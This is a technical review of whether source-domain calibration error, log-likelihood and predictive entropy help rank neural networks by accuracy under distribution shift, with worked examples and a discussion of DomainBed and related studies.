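# Source-domain calibration and uncertainty as predictors of which networks do best under distribution shift

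## The question and the measures

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a classifier may learn to detect tumours on tissue slides from a few hospitals and then run in a hospital that stains and images its slides differently. A model that names the animals in camera-trap photographs may be given pictures from traps with other angles, lighting and backgrounds. The distribution behind the training data is the *source domain*, and the distribution the model later runs on is the *target domain*. *Source accuracy* is accuracy on held-out source examples, which most papers call in-distribution accuracy. *Target accuracy*, or out-of-distribution accuracy, is accuracy on the target domain.

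People who build such classifiers usually train tens or thousands of networks, with different learning rates, training lengths, architectures and random starting weights, and then have to keep one. Often the only labelled examples come from the source domain, because labels for target data are expensive or nobody has any target data yet. They then choose using a *ranking signal*, a number computed for each network that ranks the networks by expected target accuracy.

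Source accuracy is the obvious signal, but it ignores the probabilities a network assigns to its answers. Of two networks that classify the same 90 per cent of images correctly, one may assign near-certainty to every answer, mistakes included, while the other assigns low probabilities to its wrong answers. The overconfident network has plausibly fitted quirks of the source data and will do worse elsewhere. Calibration error, negative log-likelihood and predictive entropy all reflect this difference in confidence, but whether they also help to find the networks with the highest target accuracy has to be tested.

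### The DomainBed setting

Much of the evidence comes from DomainBed or from the datasets it brought together. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a software testbed with seven image-classification datasets, each divided into domains. In domain generalization, a model trains on several source domains at once and is then tested on a target domain it has never seen. The PACS dataset, for instance, contains the same seven classes of object as art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. An experimenter trains on three of these domains, measures accuracy on the fourth, and then repeats the process with a different domain held out.

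The testbed was a response to inconsistent evaluation. New algorithms appeared every year, tested on different datasets with different architectures. Some papers did not explain how the hyperparameters (settings, such as learning rate, that training itself does not fit) were chosen, so the target data may have been used to choose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the weights and, like every learning problem, needs an assumption about how the target data relate to the source data. Algorithms differ in that assumption, so no neutral selection rule can be added afterwards. An algorithm without a rule for choosing among the networks it produces is therefore incomplete.

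Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing among trained networks. Selection by source accuracy keeps the network with the highest accuracy on held-out examples pooled from all the source domains. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains one network per source domain with that domain hidden, averages the accuracies on the hidden domains, and retrains the configuration with the highest average on all the source domains. The "oracle" rule selects on labelled target data, with a limit of 20 queries per algorithm. They did not consider it a valid way to benchmark. Across 45,900 trained networks, *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the standard practice of minimizing average loss on the pooled training data, did as well as the specialised algorithms. ERM averaged 85.7 per cent target accuracy on PACS, against 84.5 for the best earlier published result, and 67.5 on Office-Home,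 against 65.5.

DomainBed later grew to 14 algorithms. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), it showed that most earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation. The protocol is still unfinished. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that the standard definition of the task does not address pre-trained weights, even though most experiments start from them.

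Someone choosing among networks that are already trained has fewer options than DomainBed offers. Leave-one-domain-out validation requires new training runs, and the oracle requires target labels. The remaining options are source accuracy or another measure computed on source data that might work better.

### Calibration error, log-likelihood and entropy

A classifier outputs one probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is its prediction, and that highest probability is its *confidence*. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and how often the prediction is right: among many predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 per cent should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

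$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The probability runs over a particular distribution of inputs and labels. A network can therefore satisfy the condition on the source domain and violate it on the target domain.

No finite sample contains many predictions at exactly the same confidence, so in practice one sorts the predictions into $M$ bins of equal width. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

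$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the fraction of those that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. A value of zero indicates perfect calibration, though the estimate depends on the number and placement of the bins.

For example, suppose a network makes 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. In the first bin, 48 predictions are right, so accuracy is 48/60 = 0.8, which is 0.1 below confidence. In the second, 24 are right, so accuracy is 24/40 = 0.6, which equals confidence. ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Overall accuracy is 72/100 = 0.72.

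A low ECE does not imply high accuracy. A two-class network that outputs 0.5 for every image in a balanced dataset has an ECE of zero and an accuracy of one half. For this reason, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) warn in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection ...* that ECE comparisons are most meaningful among networks with high accuracy. Confidence can also change without affecting predictions. Temperature scaling, for example, divides a network's raw scores by one constant, which leaves accuracy unchanged, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

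*Negative log-likelihood* (NLL), also known as cross-entropy loss, uses the probability that the network gave to the correct class, whichever class it predicted:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \hat{\pi}(y_i \mid x_i).$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the correct class gives a loss of 0.105 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.303, so confident mistakes dominate the average. If the 100 predictions above concern two classes, the NLL is 0.596. If the network had given 0.8 instead of 0.9 to the sixty predictions, ECE would fall to zero and NLL to 0.569, with accuracy still at 0.72. NLL depends on both accuracy and calibration, and in expectation it reaches its minimum only when the network reproduces the true class probabilities. NLL can still get worse while accuracy improves. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs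 in 100 classes, and late in training its test NLL rose while its test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent.

*Predictive entropy* is the spread of the output probabilities, averaged over inputs. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, compute it as

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j} h_j(x_i)\,\log h_j(x_i),$$

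where $h_j(x_i)$ is the probability of class $j$ for input $x_i$. A two-class prediction at 0.9 has entropy −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.325 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. At 0.5 the entropy is 0.693, the two-class maximum, and at certainty it is zero. For the 100 predictions the average is 0.464. That figure would be the same if every one of them were wrong, because the formula contains no labels. Entropy is the NLL that the network would have, on average, if its probabilities were correct, and the distance from 0.464 to the actual 0.596 is the price of the sixty overconfident answers.

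Entropy requires no labels, so Vedantam and colleagues measure it on unlabelled target images as well as on source images. Anyone with a trained network and source data can compute source entropy, but target entropy cannot be measured until target images are available.

### Comparing two orderings

To judge a ranking signal, researchers take a set of networks whose target accuracy they do know and ask how closely the order by the signal matches the order by target accuracy. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. With $n$ networks and no ties,

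$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a network's two ranks. It is 1 when the orders agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Only order counts, which suits a problem of choosing. For measures such as ECE, where lower is better, it is usual to flip the sign so that a positive value means that better calibration goes with higher target accuracy.

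Five invented networks show the arithmetic. The last two columns belong to the adjustment described below.

| Network | Source accuracy | Source ECE | Target accuracy | Target accuracy predicted from source accuracy | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.712 | −0.012 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.686 | +0.024 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.660 | −0.020 |
| D | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.634 | +0.016 |
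| E | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.608 | −0.008 |

The networks rank B, A, D, C, E by target accuracy and A, B, C, D, E by source accuracy. Four networks are one place off, so the squared rank differences sum to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Ranking them by ECE, lowest first, gives A, B, E, C, D. The squared differences from the target ranking then sum to 10, and ρ is 0.5. This is lower than the ρ for source accuracy, although 0.5 taken alone looks like a useful signal.

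ECE may be useful only because well-calibrated networks also tend to be accurate on the source domain. The *adjusted score* controls for source accuracy. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fit a straight line that predicts target accuracy from source accuracy, take each network's residual (its actual target accuracy minus the prediction), and correlate the measure with the residuals. In the table, the fitted line is 1.3 × source accuracy − 0.458. The order by residual is B, D, E, A, C. The squared rank differences from the ECE order sum to 20, so the adjusted score is exactly 0, meaning that ECE adds nothing to the prediction from source accuracy for these five networks.

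The same thing happens with real measures. Wenzel and colleagues also tested classification error on artificially corrupted copies of the source images. This error had an average rank correlation of 0.44 with target error, close to the 0.49 for plain source error, but its adjusted score was 0.01. A reader who saw only the raw correlation might conclude that the extra computation is worthwhile.

The adjustment subtracts source accuracy from target accuracy but leaves it in the measure, so a measure that is nearly a copy of source accuracy cannot score high. If its linear correlation with source accuracy is 0.9, its correlation with the residuals cannot exceed about 0.44. A low adjusted score therefore means that the measure adds little to source accuracy, though it may still be a fair signal by itself. Wenzel and colleagues compute each correlation within one pair of source and target datasets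 and then average, with equal weight for each task. If they pooled all the networks instead, a trend would appear even if none existed within any pair, because an easy pair would contribute points with high values on both axes and a hard pair points with low values. However, a middling average can result from strong positive correlations on some pairs and strong negative ones on others.

### Source accuracy as the yardstick

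The source labels needed to compute ECE or NLL also give source accuracy. A new signal is useful only if it predicts performance under shift better than source accuracy does, or improves the prediction when combined with it.

On some distribution shifts, source accuracy predicts target accuracy so well that a second predictor, such as calibration, can add almost nothing. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, and plotted target accuracy against source accuracy on a probit scale, which stretches the regions near 0 and 1. On many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. Between CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2, a later re-collection of it, the line accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variance across 1,060 models. Changing the hyperparameters,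 the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line rather than off it.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, the tissue-slide task, networks with 95 per cent source accuracy ranged from about 50 per cent (chance level) to 95 per cent on the unseen hospital. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reported that where the accuracies fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree with each other fall on nearly the same line, and where the accuracy relation is weak, the agreement relation is weak too.

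Wenzel and colleagues then fine-tuned over 31,000 networks (continued training them after their initial training on the large image collection ImageNet) and tested them on 172 pairs of source and target datasets. The rising line was one of four patterns. On some pairs, the networks had nearly identical source accuracy and widely different target accuracy. On others, target accuracy was poor whatever the source accuracy, and on the rest the points formed a shapeless cloud. The pattern depended mostly on the task. Office-Home and DomainNet gave rising lines, the simulated car interiors of SVIRO gave near-vertical ones, and the camera-trap photographs of Terra Incognita gave flat lines or clouds. Because no pair showed a falling trend, Wenzel and colleagues still recommend maximizing source accuracy, which was also the best predictor of target accuracy among the measures they took from source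 data alone. Naganuma and colleagues likewise found that once source accuracy was high enough, it correlated so highly with target accuracy that selecting networks by source accuracy picked near-optimal ones.

A second signal would be most valuable in the vertical pattern, where source accuracy cannot separate the networks. Wenzel and colleagues checked whether the same networks did best across pairs with this pattern, as one would expect if some stable property of a network were responsible. Discouragingly, the order looked largely random from pair to pair.

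More recent papers question the benchmarks. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard target sets and found subsets, sometimes covering more than half of the set, on which higher source accuracy goes with *lower* target accuracy. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks on which target accuracy rises with source accuracy lack the shifts that would reduce the accuracy of networks relying on unstable shortcuts. If they are right, source accuracy looks like a good predictor partly because of which target sets people collect. That would weaken the case for source accuracy without strengthening the case for source ECE, which may not predict target accuracy on those other sets either.

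### Three questions about calibration under shift

Papers on calibration and distribution shift often run together three questions:

- Does source calibration predict target calibration?
- Does target calibration go with target accuracy?
- Does source calibration predict target accuracy?

People who act on a network's predicted probabilities need its calibration to carry over from source to target. Wenzel and colleagues found that calibration carried over less well than any of their other measures.

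The evidence is mixed on whether calibration and accuracy go together when both are measured on the target domain. Naganuma and colleagues fine-tuned 100 pre-trained models and found that larger ones tended to have both higher target accuracy and lower target ECE. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) reports nearly the opposite within a single training run. It tracks perplexity, the exponential of average NLL, across saved versions of a model. On source data, perplexity improved along with the classification score (correlation −0.94), but the version with the best target accuracy had one of the worst target perplexities because its confidence had grown.

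Source calibration may fail to predict target accuracy even if source ECE correlates with target ECE and target ECE correlates with target accuracy. Suppose both rank correlations are 0.6 across some set of networks, with the sign of ECE flipped so that higher is better. The rank correlation between source ECE and target accuracy could then lie anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

Only that last correlation is useful for choosing a network. Measuring target ECE requires labelled target data, and anyone with that data can measure target accuracy directly.

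## What theory says about calibration on one domain

A network can be perfectly calibrated on the source domain and have any target accuracy. Calibration is only one of two things a good probability forecast needs. NLL depends on both, so it is the natural place to start.

### Splitting the log-likelihood

Take all the inputs to which a network assigns the same vector of class probabilities $p$, and let $q$ be the true class frequencies among those inputs. Their expected NLL is $-\sum_j q_j \log p_j$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_j q_j \log q_j$ gives

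$$-\sum_j q_j \log p_j \;=\; \sum_j q_j \log\frac{q_j}{p_j} \;-\; \sum_j q_j \log q_j .$$

The sum with the fraction is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $q$ and $p$. It is zero when the stated probabilities equal the true frequencies and positive otherwise, so it measures miscalibration. The remaining term is the entropy of $q$, which is low when inputs that share an output nearly all belong to one class. Averaging over all outputs gives

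$$\mathbb{E}[\text{NLL}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[H(q)]}_{\text{refinement}} .$$

Statisticians call the second term *refinement*, and the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) credits the general form of the split to DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983. In *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025), Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues interpret the calibration term as the loss that the best possible remapping of the outputs would remove, and refinement as the loss that would remain. In the example of 100 two-class predictions, correcting the sixty overconfident ones lowered the NLL from 0.596 to 0.569, so 0.027 was calibration and 0.569 was refinement.

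The split also shows the problem with a network that always outputs the class frequencies, such as the two-class network that answers 0.5 to everything. Its calibration term is zero, but its refinement term is at its maximum, the entropy of the labels. On CIFAR-10, the example that *h-calibration* (2025) uses, that maximum is log 10, or 2.303.

Refinement is closer to accuracy than calibration is, but it isn't the same thing. Suppose one two-class network is certain and right on half its inputs and gives each class probability 0.5 on the rest, while another gives its predicted class probability 0.8 on every input and is right 80 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has lower NLL (0.347 against 0.500) and lower accuracy (75 per cent against 80). So NLL need not rank even perfectly calibrated networks by accuracy on the domain where it is measured.

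The two terms also move separately during training. Berta and colleagues tracked both for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found that they reached their minima at different epochs. Validation loss was lowest at an epoch where neither term was at its minimum. One network may therefore have a lower source NLL than another because either term is lower.

ECE is narrower than the calibration term above because it evaluates only the confidence in the predicted class, not how the remaining probability is spread. *Beyond calibration* (2022) proves a similar decomposition for this weaker kind of calibration.

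### Temperature scaling and rankings

Temperature scaling works on the raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities. It replaces the usual conversion by

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

with a single positive temperature $T$ for all inputs. Dividing every score by the same positive number cannot change which is largest, so the predicted class stays the same on every input, from any domain. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that entropy rises with $T$. The probabilities approach a uniform distribution as $T$ grows and certainty in the top class as $T$ approaches zero (barring ties). They also show that among linear maps of the scores, temperature scaling is the only kind that never changes a prediction.

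Consider a two-class network that always has confidence 0.9 and is right 90 per cent of the time on the source domain. Its measures at three temperatures are:

| Temperature | Confidence | Source accuracy | ECE | NLL | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.90 | 0.088 | 0.452 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.90 | 0.150 | 0.398 | 0.562 |

The decisions are identical in all three rows, so accuracy is the same on every domain. Refinement is also the same (0.325), because the transformation is reversible and so loses no information. Only the calibration term changes, and ECE and entropy change with it. A ranking by ECE therefore reflects how the scores are scaled, and perhaps also something about the classifier.

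Recalibration can even eliminate the ranking of networks by source ECE. If each network's confidence is replaced with a constant equal to its accuracy on held-out source data, every network has an ECE near zero and its predictions don't change. Results like this led Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, to warn that trivial recalibration can look state of the art when papers report only calibration and accuracy.

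NLL has a milder form of the same problem. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) warns that comparing log-likelihoods at poorly chosen temperatures can produce an arbitrary ranking, and recommends comparing each network at its own best temperature. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) reports that temperature scaling, averaging several networks and averaging weights can reverse which of two models looks better. Mattei and Loureiro show that at the temperature that minimises NLL on a set of labelled data, the average NLL on that set equals the average predictive entropy. Ranking temperature-scaled networks by entropy on those data therefore gives the same order as ranking them by NLL.

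The ECE of networks that have not been recalibrated after training could still be informative. For example, a problem in training could cause both overconfidence and lower target accuracy. Evidence for such a link has to come from comparing trained networks under equal treatment, because the link does not follow from the definition of ECE.

### A stable feature and a spurious one

A simplified version of Coloured MNIST shows how badly source measures can go wrong under shift. The original benchmark, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), consists of handwritten digits in red or green. Random label noise limits a classifier that uses only digit shape to 75 per cent accuracy. In training, colour matches the label more often than shape does. *Fishr* (2021) reports that colour matches the label 90 and 80 per cent of the time in the two training domains and 10 per cent in the test domain.

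In an example with one source domain and two equally common classes, a stable feature agrees with the label 75 per cent of the time in both the source and target domains. A spurious feature agrees 90 per cent of the time in the source and 10 per cent in the target. One network uses only the stable feature and assigns a probability of 0.75 to the class that feature indicates. Another uses only the spurious feature and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the class it indicates.

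| | Stable network | Spurious network |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Source ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Source NLL | 0.562 | 0.325 |
| Source entropy | 0.562 | 0.325 |
| Target accuracy | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Target ECE | 0 | 0.80 |
| Target NLL | 0.562 | 2.083 |
| Target entropy | 0.562 | 0.325 |

The networks have the same source ECE. Selecting by source NLL, entropy or accuracy would pick the spurious network, which gets 10 per cent accuracy on the target. Measuring entropy on unlabelled target images does not help either, because that network is exactly as confident there as on the source.

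Changing one network's temperature can break the tie in ECE in either direction. At a temperature of 2, the spurious network outputs 0.75 and has an ECE of 0.15, so the stable network has the lower ECE. If the stable network is instead given a temperature of 0.5, it outputs 0.9 with 75 per cent accuracy, so its ECE is 0.15 and the spurious network has the lower ECE.

A network that learned everything in the source data would be no more accurate than one that used only the spurious feature. If the two features are independent given the label, the best possible source predictor assigns probability 27/28 (about 0.96) to the indicated class when they agree, and 0.75 to the class the spurious feature indicates when they disagree. Its prediction always matches the spurious feature, so its accuracy is also 90 per cent on the source and 10 per cent on the target. Its source NLL is 0.277, the lowest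 possible.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) splits refinement into such an irreducible part and a part for the information that a network discards between input and output. By that account, the spurious network discards about 0.05 nats of source information and the stable network about 0.29. The stable network discards exactly the information that would have misled it on the target, but no measure of source fit can reflect that benefit.

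A second source domain would provide a check, because 0.9 cannot be the right output both where colour matches 90 per cent of the time and where it matches 80 per cent. A theorem about calibration on several domains builds on this. A single source domain provides no such check, and unlabelled target data cannot fully replace it. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied language models that grade answers by giving the probability that each is correct. They prove that for any recalibration procedure that uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data, there are two target domains that it cannot tell apart, and its calibration error is 1/4 or more on at least one of them.

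Accuracy is no more guaranteed to hold under shift than calibration is. Reversing every label in a two-class target domain changes a network's accuracy from $a$ to $1-a$. This leaves the source data and the target inputs unchanged but reverses the ranking of the networks, so a signal whose correlation with target accuracy was 0.8 now has a correlation of −0.8. Any claim that a source measure predicts target accuracy therefore rests on an assumption about which shifts occur.

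Real networks also combine good source calibration with reliance on shortcuts. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, fine-tuned five language models on eight text-classification tasks. They counted a prediction as shortcut-based when the words that influenced it most were among those most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. On judging grammatical acceptability, BERT had an ECE of 0.11 and based 67 per cent of its predictions on shortcuts, while BART had an ECE of 0.22 and a shortcut share of 54 per cent. Bihani and Rayz describe this link between lower ECE and more shortcut use as the general pattern, but it fails on the question-classification task, where BERT had both the highest shortcut share and by far the highest ECE. They took these measurements on each task's own data, so the results don't show how much relying on shortcuts hurts performance under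 shift.

Delaunay's *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) did measure that effect, in models that return probabilities over fixed options in a single pass, without writing text. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an ECE of 0.037 and an accuracy of 86 per cent when classifying how pairs of sentences in the e-SNLI dataset relate. On HANS, whose sentence pairs are designed so that shortcuts such as word overlap fail, its accuracy fell to 66 per cent, with an average confidence of 0.88. A four-billion-parameter model from the same family had nearly the same ECE on e-SNLI, 0.029, and scored 93 per cent on HANS.

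Across his five models, the rank correlation with HANS accuracy is −0.3 for negated source ECE and 0.3 for source accuracy. Five models, with each ECE estimated from 300 examples or fewer, are too little evidence to establish either correlation, but they do illustrate that the pattern in the two-feature example can occur in practice.

### The calibration generalization gap

The best theoretical case for a link comes from training and test data of the same kind. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, start from an inequality that always holds:

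$$\text{test ECE} \;\le\; \text{training ECE} + |\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}| .$$

They then make two empirical claims about networks trained with cross-entropy loss. The first is that training ECE is close to zero, even when the network still makes many errors on its training set. The second is that the difference between test and training ECE is no larger than the generalization gap, the difference between test and training error. If both claims hold, a network with a small generalization gap must be well calibrated on test data.

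The experiments used CIFAR-5m, a synthetic set of millions of small images, mostly in a version with only cars and trucks. Networks of several architectures trained on a fixed set of 10,000 images for 100 epochs, long enough to fit every label. In one run with a small vision transformer, test ECE stayed below 0.05 for roughly the first thousand batches, although test error was above 20 per cent at first. The network then began to overfit, training ECE went to zero, and test ECE rose until it was close to test error. The inequality between the two gaps held throughout training for all the architectures.

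The climb happens because a network that has fitted every training label can keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain, which pushes its confidence towards 1 on test images too. When confidence is 1 everywhere, the gap between confidence and accuracy is the error rate. Test ECE then ranks networks correctly, but only because it equals test error, which can be computed directly from the same labels. Adjusting the score to remove what source accuracy already explains would leave no predictive signal.

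Outside that regime, test ECE is less closely tied to test error. When Carrell and colleagues gave a network fresh images at every epoch, its test ECE stayed at or below 0.05 across a wide range of test errors. The bound also allows a less accurate network to have a lower ECE. If the claims hold, a network with 30 per cent training error and 31 per cent test error must have a test ECE of about 0.01 or less, whereas one with no training error and 8 per cent test error may have an ECE of 0.08. Selecting the network with the lower ECE would then mean selecting the one with almost four times the test error.

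Carrell and colleagues say that neither claim is universally true. Others have proved related statements under explicit conditions. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) shows that calibration error is similar on training and test data for training methods that behave alike on both in a strong sense. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) bounds the expected difference between training and test ECE. But these results concern fresh data from the same distribution. The same inequality still holds with source and target in place of training and test, but nothing then limits the gap. In the two-feature example the gap is 0.8. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports a classifier with an ECE of about 1.5 per cent on its two source sets of digit images and about 16 per cent on a third set.

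### An upper bound on target error

One result does claim to carry source calibration across a shift. Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, derive an upper bound that target calibration error and target classification error share, with source calibration error as one of its terms. For a network $h$ that outputs a probability in a two-class problem from $d$ features, they state that with high probability

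$$\varepsilon_{\text{target}}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{source}}(h) + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + (\text{a term that shrinks with more data}).$$

Here $\varepsilon(h)$ is the mean squared distance between the outputs of the network and a calibrated reference predictor. $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix after each feature is rescaled to unit variance, and it is small when some features nearly duplicate others. $\Delta$ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any network in the class can reach. A second inequality has the same right-hand side, and its left-hand side is target squared error plus a term for how decisive the predictions are, minus 1.

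The assumptions are strong. The relation between inputs and labels must be the same in both domains, which rules out the two-feature example from the start. Each feature must have the same distribution in source and target, every pair of features must be jointly Gaussian, and the output must be a sum of functions of single features. The proof further assumes that target calibration error is never below source calibration error. The reference predictor is also less well defined than it seems, because many predictors are perfectly calibrated, including the one that always outputs the class frequencies.

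A more basic problem is that both inequalities hold for every network, whatever its source calibration. The rescaled covariance matrix has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues average 1 and the smallest cannot exceed 1. Hence $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is at least $d$, the number of features. The left-hand side of the first inequality is a mean squared difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and the left-hand side of the second cannot exceed 1 either. Oh and colleagues concede that the bound seems quite loose in high dimensions and rely on their experiments, but it is vacuous in any number of dimensions.

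The proof also wrongly applies the triangle inequality to mean squared error. The squared distance between outputs of 0 and 1 is 1, but the squared distances from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 add up to only 0.5. Including an extra factor of 2 each time the inequality is used would fix this step but loosen the bound further.

Even a sharp upper bound on target error may not rank networks correctly. For example, a network with a bound of 0.3 could have an error of 0.28, while one with a bound of 0.5 has an error of 0.05. The order of the bounds is sure to match the order of the errors if both errors are close enough to their bounds, but not in general.

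Oh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on ImageNet with five methods and tested the results on five shifted versions of ImageNet. Their own method, CaRot, adds a penalty meant to raise $\sigma_{\min}$ and trains the network partly on the soft predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself. It averaged 62.6 per cent accuracy on the shifted versions, against 61.0 for the next best method.

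Across the five fine-tuned networks, the rank correlation with target accuracy is 0.9 for source ECE and 0.8 for source accuracy. After temperature scaling, the correlation for ECE drops to 0.4. CaRot falls from second-best source ECE to fourth, though it is still the most accurate network on the target. These correlations could easily change with so few networks, but the drop matches the prediction from the temperature argument.

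Oh and colleagues also varied the weight on the soft predictions they had added to improve source calibration. A weight of 1 gave the lowest source ECE, 0.039, and a target accuracy of 62.2 per cent. Doubling the weight raised source ECE to 0.063, and target accuracy also rose slightly, to 62.5 per cent.

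## Predictive entropy in 12,000 networks trained from several domains

Theory leaves open whether uncertainty on the source domain helps to rank networks in practice. Vedantam and colleagues tested predictive entropy for this purpose on about 12,000 ERM networks, although they began with a different question. They wanted to know whether a well-known theory of domain adaptation, which Ben-David and colleagues published in 2007 and extended in 2010, explains which ERM networks do well on new domains. The theory bounds target error by a sum of three terms:

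$$\text{target error} \;\le\; \text{source error} + \text{divergence} + \lambda .$$

The divergence is large when a classifier can easily tell source inputs from target inputs by the network's internal features. Like $\Delta$ in the bound of Oh and colleagues, $\lambda$ is the lowest achievable combined source and target error, so computing it requires target labels. In the trained networks, $\lambda$ was small, but the divergence was large even when a network did well on the target. Source error alone had a rank correlation of 0.712 with target error, but adding the best version of the divergence lowered it to about 0.15. Adding the larger and mostly irrelevant divergence obscured the useful signal in source error, which prompted a search for other measures.

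### Training and scoring the networks

Vedantam and colleagues trained the networks on three DomainBed datasets. Roughly 6,000 networks used RotatedMNIST, which consists of handwritten digits and treats each angle of rotation as a domain. About 3,000 used PACS, and about 3,000 used VLCS, which combines photographs from four older collections. For every set of training domains, the researchers drew 100 random hyperparameter settings, varying learning rate and batch size on all three datasets, and dropout and weight decay only on PACS and VLCS. The learning rates on RotatedMNIST spanned a factor of 100, which helps produce both good and bad networks. The researchers trained each network for 5,000 steps and kept the final version.

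They split the target data in half, computed entropy on the images in one half and measured target error on the other. They then calculated Spearman's coefficient within each group of comparable networks and averaged over the groups. Before averaging, they flipped the sign of any measure that correlated negatively with target error. This makes slight use of the target labels, and it affects some measures more than others. For the path norm, the sign that fitted the data was the opposite of what theory predicts.

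To test whether a measure helps predict target error when source error is already known, they fitted a regression on both and ranked the networks by its predictions. They did this once with the same coefficients for all datasets and domains, and once with separate coefficients for each group.

| Signal | Alone | With source error, same coefficients everywhere | With source error, separate coefficients |
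|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.712 | – | – |
| Source entropy | 0.598 | 0.712 | 0.705 |
| Target entropy | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |

### Source entropy repeats source error

Source entropy ranks networks less well than source error, and combining the two gives 0.712, the same as source error alone. Vedantam and colleagues explain that source entropy gives much the same information as source error. On RotatedMNIST, the rank correlation between the two was 0.857.

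If source entropy were related to target error only through source error, and the relations were linear, the correlation between source entropy and target error would be about 0.857 × 0.712 = 0.610. The observed correlation is 0.598, which supports this explanation. The check is rough because 0.857 comes from one dataset, while 0.712 and 0.598 are averages over three.

If the networks are about equally well calibrated, their rankings by source entropy and source accuracy should partly agree. Among calibrated networks, the most accurate are also the most confident, so they have the lowest entropy. Choosing the network with the lowest source entropy means choosing the most confident one, the opposite of what someone worried about overconfidence would do. The two rankings differ mainly where a network is more or less confident than its accuracy warrants. Only these differences could have added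 information beyond source accuracy, and they did not improve the ranking.

The source-entropy result is only indirect evidence about calibration, partly because Vedantam and colleagues computed entropy on the training images. Carrell and colleagues showed that a network's calibration on images it has fitted is a poor guide to its calibration on new ones. A direct test would need calibration error on held-out source data, which the study does not include. In their supplement, Vedantam and colleagues mention 40 measures and tabulate 39, none of which is a calibration error or a log-likelihood. Most are versions of the divergence or compare a network's behaviour on source and target inputs. Only four need no target data. Source error was the best of these by a clear margin (0.712), followed by source entropy (0.598), the path norm, which measures the size of the weights (0.390), and sharpness,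 which is how quickly the loss rises when the weights change (0.117).

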